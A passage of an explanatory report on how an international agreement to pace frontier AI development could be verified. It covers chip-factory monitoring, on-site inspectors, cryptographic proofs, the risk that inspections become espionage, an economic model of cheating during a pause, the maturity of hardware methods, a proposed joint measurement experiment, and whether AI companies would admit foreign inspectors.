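The clause on factories may be the most practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Monitors at a few plants could track most new AI chips from the time they are made, although China has its own smaller supply chain. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing, but it might accept monitoring under a separate agreement. It already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

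Others think simple methods would be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors beside staff in laboratories and data centers to question employees and examine equipment by hand, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. That would make an unapproved run very hard to hide, but it would also expose the rest of the work at those sites to foreign inspectors.

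Cryptography might remove this conflict. As an article in Lawfare explains, a developer could run an agreed program on its private data and give the other side only the result, with evidence that it had used the right program and data. Information barriers were meant to do the same for warheads. In MIRI's design, such cryptographic proofs are a fallback until the technique matures.

On 24 November 2026 twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need testing, as well as the involvement of governments and companies. The paper does not commit either government, but researchers from the two countries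 were able to agree on what to test.

### Monitoring that also spies

Daley doubts that better technology will resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy, because tools that help inspectors analyze data also help them spy. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could reveal how often a laboratory ran large experiments. Records of chips going out of service could show how reliable a country's computing was. An inspector could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

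He describes the loop this creates. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. The American dispute over Soviet test yields went through a similar cycle. His remedy is "filterability," which means the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He writes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but that nobody has shown this works across a whole inspection system when the opponent is a government.

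The MIRI draft would do badly by that standard. It requires inspectors to protect secrets, but it also requires its technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. That body could also ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored run, so the draft, read literally, could give one country's new model to the other. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive military or intelligence sites. That makes it easier for governments to accept, but those sites would also be the natural place to hide a secret project.

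A limit on training compute also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match the result of the 10²⁶ run with a twenty-seventh of the computing, or about 1,100 chips for 100 days. Satellites can easily find a site large enough for the original run, but they might miss one that small. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although rules on research require inspectors to read code.

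Training is also no longer the only way to make a model more capable. Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, so the same model does better when given more computing power at run time. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run to declare. Scher and colleagues admit they don't know how hard it would be to monitor what finished models are doing.

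A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could confirm that missiles were gone by watching crews destroy them, but watching a company delete a model can't confirm that no copy exists. An inspection that finds a banned training run after it has finished may therefore come too late, and Daley wants checks during training.

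*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how long a monitored pause in AI development could last. One country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop developing more capable systems but keep adding chips. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader, but its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. The leader has those 12 months to notice and respond.

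Computing power doubles every six months, but the model assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. By the 24th month of the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. A shorter warning requires closer monitoring, which eventually costs more than either country gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out any agreement from the start. Even at half the cost, the five-year pause that Gan is testing would fail a little over halfway through.

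Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, so the dates mean little, but the mechanism is sound and poses a problem for the parity view. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity may make an agreement easier to sign, but in this model it also makes cheating quicker. The model's cost of monitoring excludes the secrets that inspectors might learn, and including them would presumably shorten the pause further. Limits on chip production, which the MIRI draft permits, would lengthen the pause by slowing the growth in computing power.

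*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and records the usual objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, it has uses throughout the economy, and private companies do much of the development. One study it covers found that countries needed more trust to share complex nuclear safety technology than simple technology, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Equipment for checking AI would also be complex.

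### Built, tested and proposed

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods from ready to speculative and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and perhaps another four years to spread widely enough. H100s already have counters, but these were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

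| Method | State in late 2026 | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Usable now for large sites | Location and rough size |
| Cloud companies' billing and power records | Companies already keep them | Customers, and the timing and scale of their work |
| Software that recognizes training | Tested on cooperative operators | The kind of work |
| Location by signal delay | Proposed, using existing technology | Location |
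| Gateway that fingerprints traffic | A design on paper | Probably the volume and timing of traffic |
| Rerunning samples of a declared run | A pilot system under construction | Code, data and weights, unless the equipment hides them |
| Secure counters inside chips | No working prototype | Total operations |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | Research | Almost nothing beyond the answer |

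Amodo, the engineering company building the pilot, describes it in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is meant to check narrow claims without showing inspectors the weights or the training data. The practical problems are considerable. An early test of a related idea tried to clear a rack's memory so that nothing undeclared could stay in it. The wipe reportedly took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes.

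Researchers also disagree about which methods an agreement needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four use checks built into the chips, three rerun declared work, and one gathers chips into monitored facilities. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even an accurate count of total operations would not be enough to catch secret development. If so, inspectors would still need to rerun some of the work even if the chips had secure counters.

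### What an AI version of the 1988 experiment would test

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device while both sides measured it, which let them test their instruments before settling the rules. For AI, each country could train a model at one of its own sites while a team from the other took measurements. Training a model of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips would take about 29 days at the speed assumed above. If the hosts used a published design and public data, the exercise would expose no trade secrets.

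The hosts would choose the exact size of the training run and keep it to themselves, and the visitors would estimate it from the chip count, power readings and logs. The difference between the two figures would be the error. The experiment should include several runs, because one would settle as little as the single Nevada explosion did. In some runs, the hosts should divert a few percent of the chips to other work without telling the visitors which runs these were. The results would show how often the method missed cheating, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether it detected cheating before training ended.

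A separate team should then take everything the visitors recorded and try to work out what the hosts wanted to hide. Daley recommends testing for leaks over repeated checks and in combination with other information, because a reading that is harmless by itself may reveal a secret when combined with others. The experiment should also use both Chinese and American chips. An honest run on Huawei's processors may give slightly different numbers when the visitors repeat it on Nvidia's, so the two sides will have to agree in advance how large a difference to allow.

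American export controls could be an obstacle, as they were to the joint seismic station near Moscow. To repeat Chinese work, the American team might have to bring restricted chips into China. The technical work can also take too long. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban. Daley wants short cycles that could start with separate national or unofficial exercises. An experiment at declared sites would also provide no information about undeclared ones.

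### Whether AI companies would let inspectors in

Chemical companies supported inspections partly because they had stopped making chemical weapons, and inspections put only the secrets of their other products at risk. For Anthropic or OpenAI, the model under inspection is the main product. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. If the technical body decided that it could not check what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A company with $900 million of chips at one site would have a strong reason to fight both rules.

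AI companies share the chemical makers' interest in having foreign competitors face the same inspections. An American laboratory that slowed down would want proof that Chinese ones had slowed down too. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request shows that senior people in the industry want verification to exist, but it does not commit their companies to admitting inspectors.

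The companies' own promises go a little further. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company and assess its systems, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

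These steps could make inspection easier to accept later. Companies would get used to outsiders, as chemical firms did in practice inspections, and would learn what they could show and what they needed to conceal. The evaluators could also test the equipment that a treaty would use. But an evaluator who reports on an American company to Americans gives Beijing no evidence of its own, and the commitments leave out the Chinese companies that American firms would most want inspected. Under the reported terms, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to admit an inspector who answers to a foreign government.
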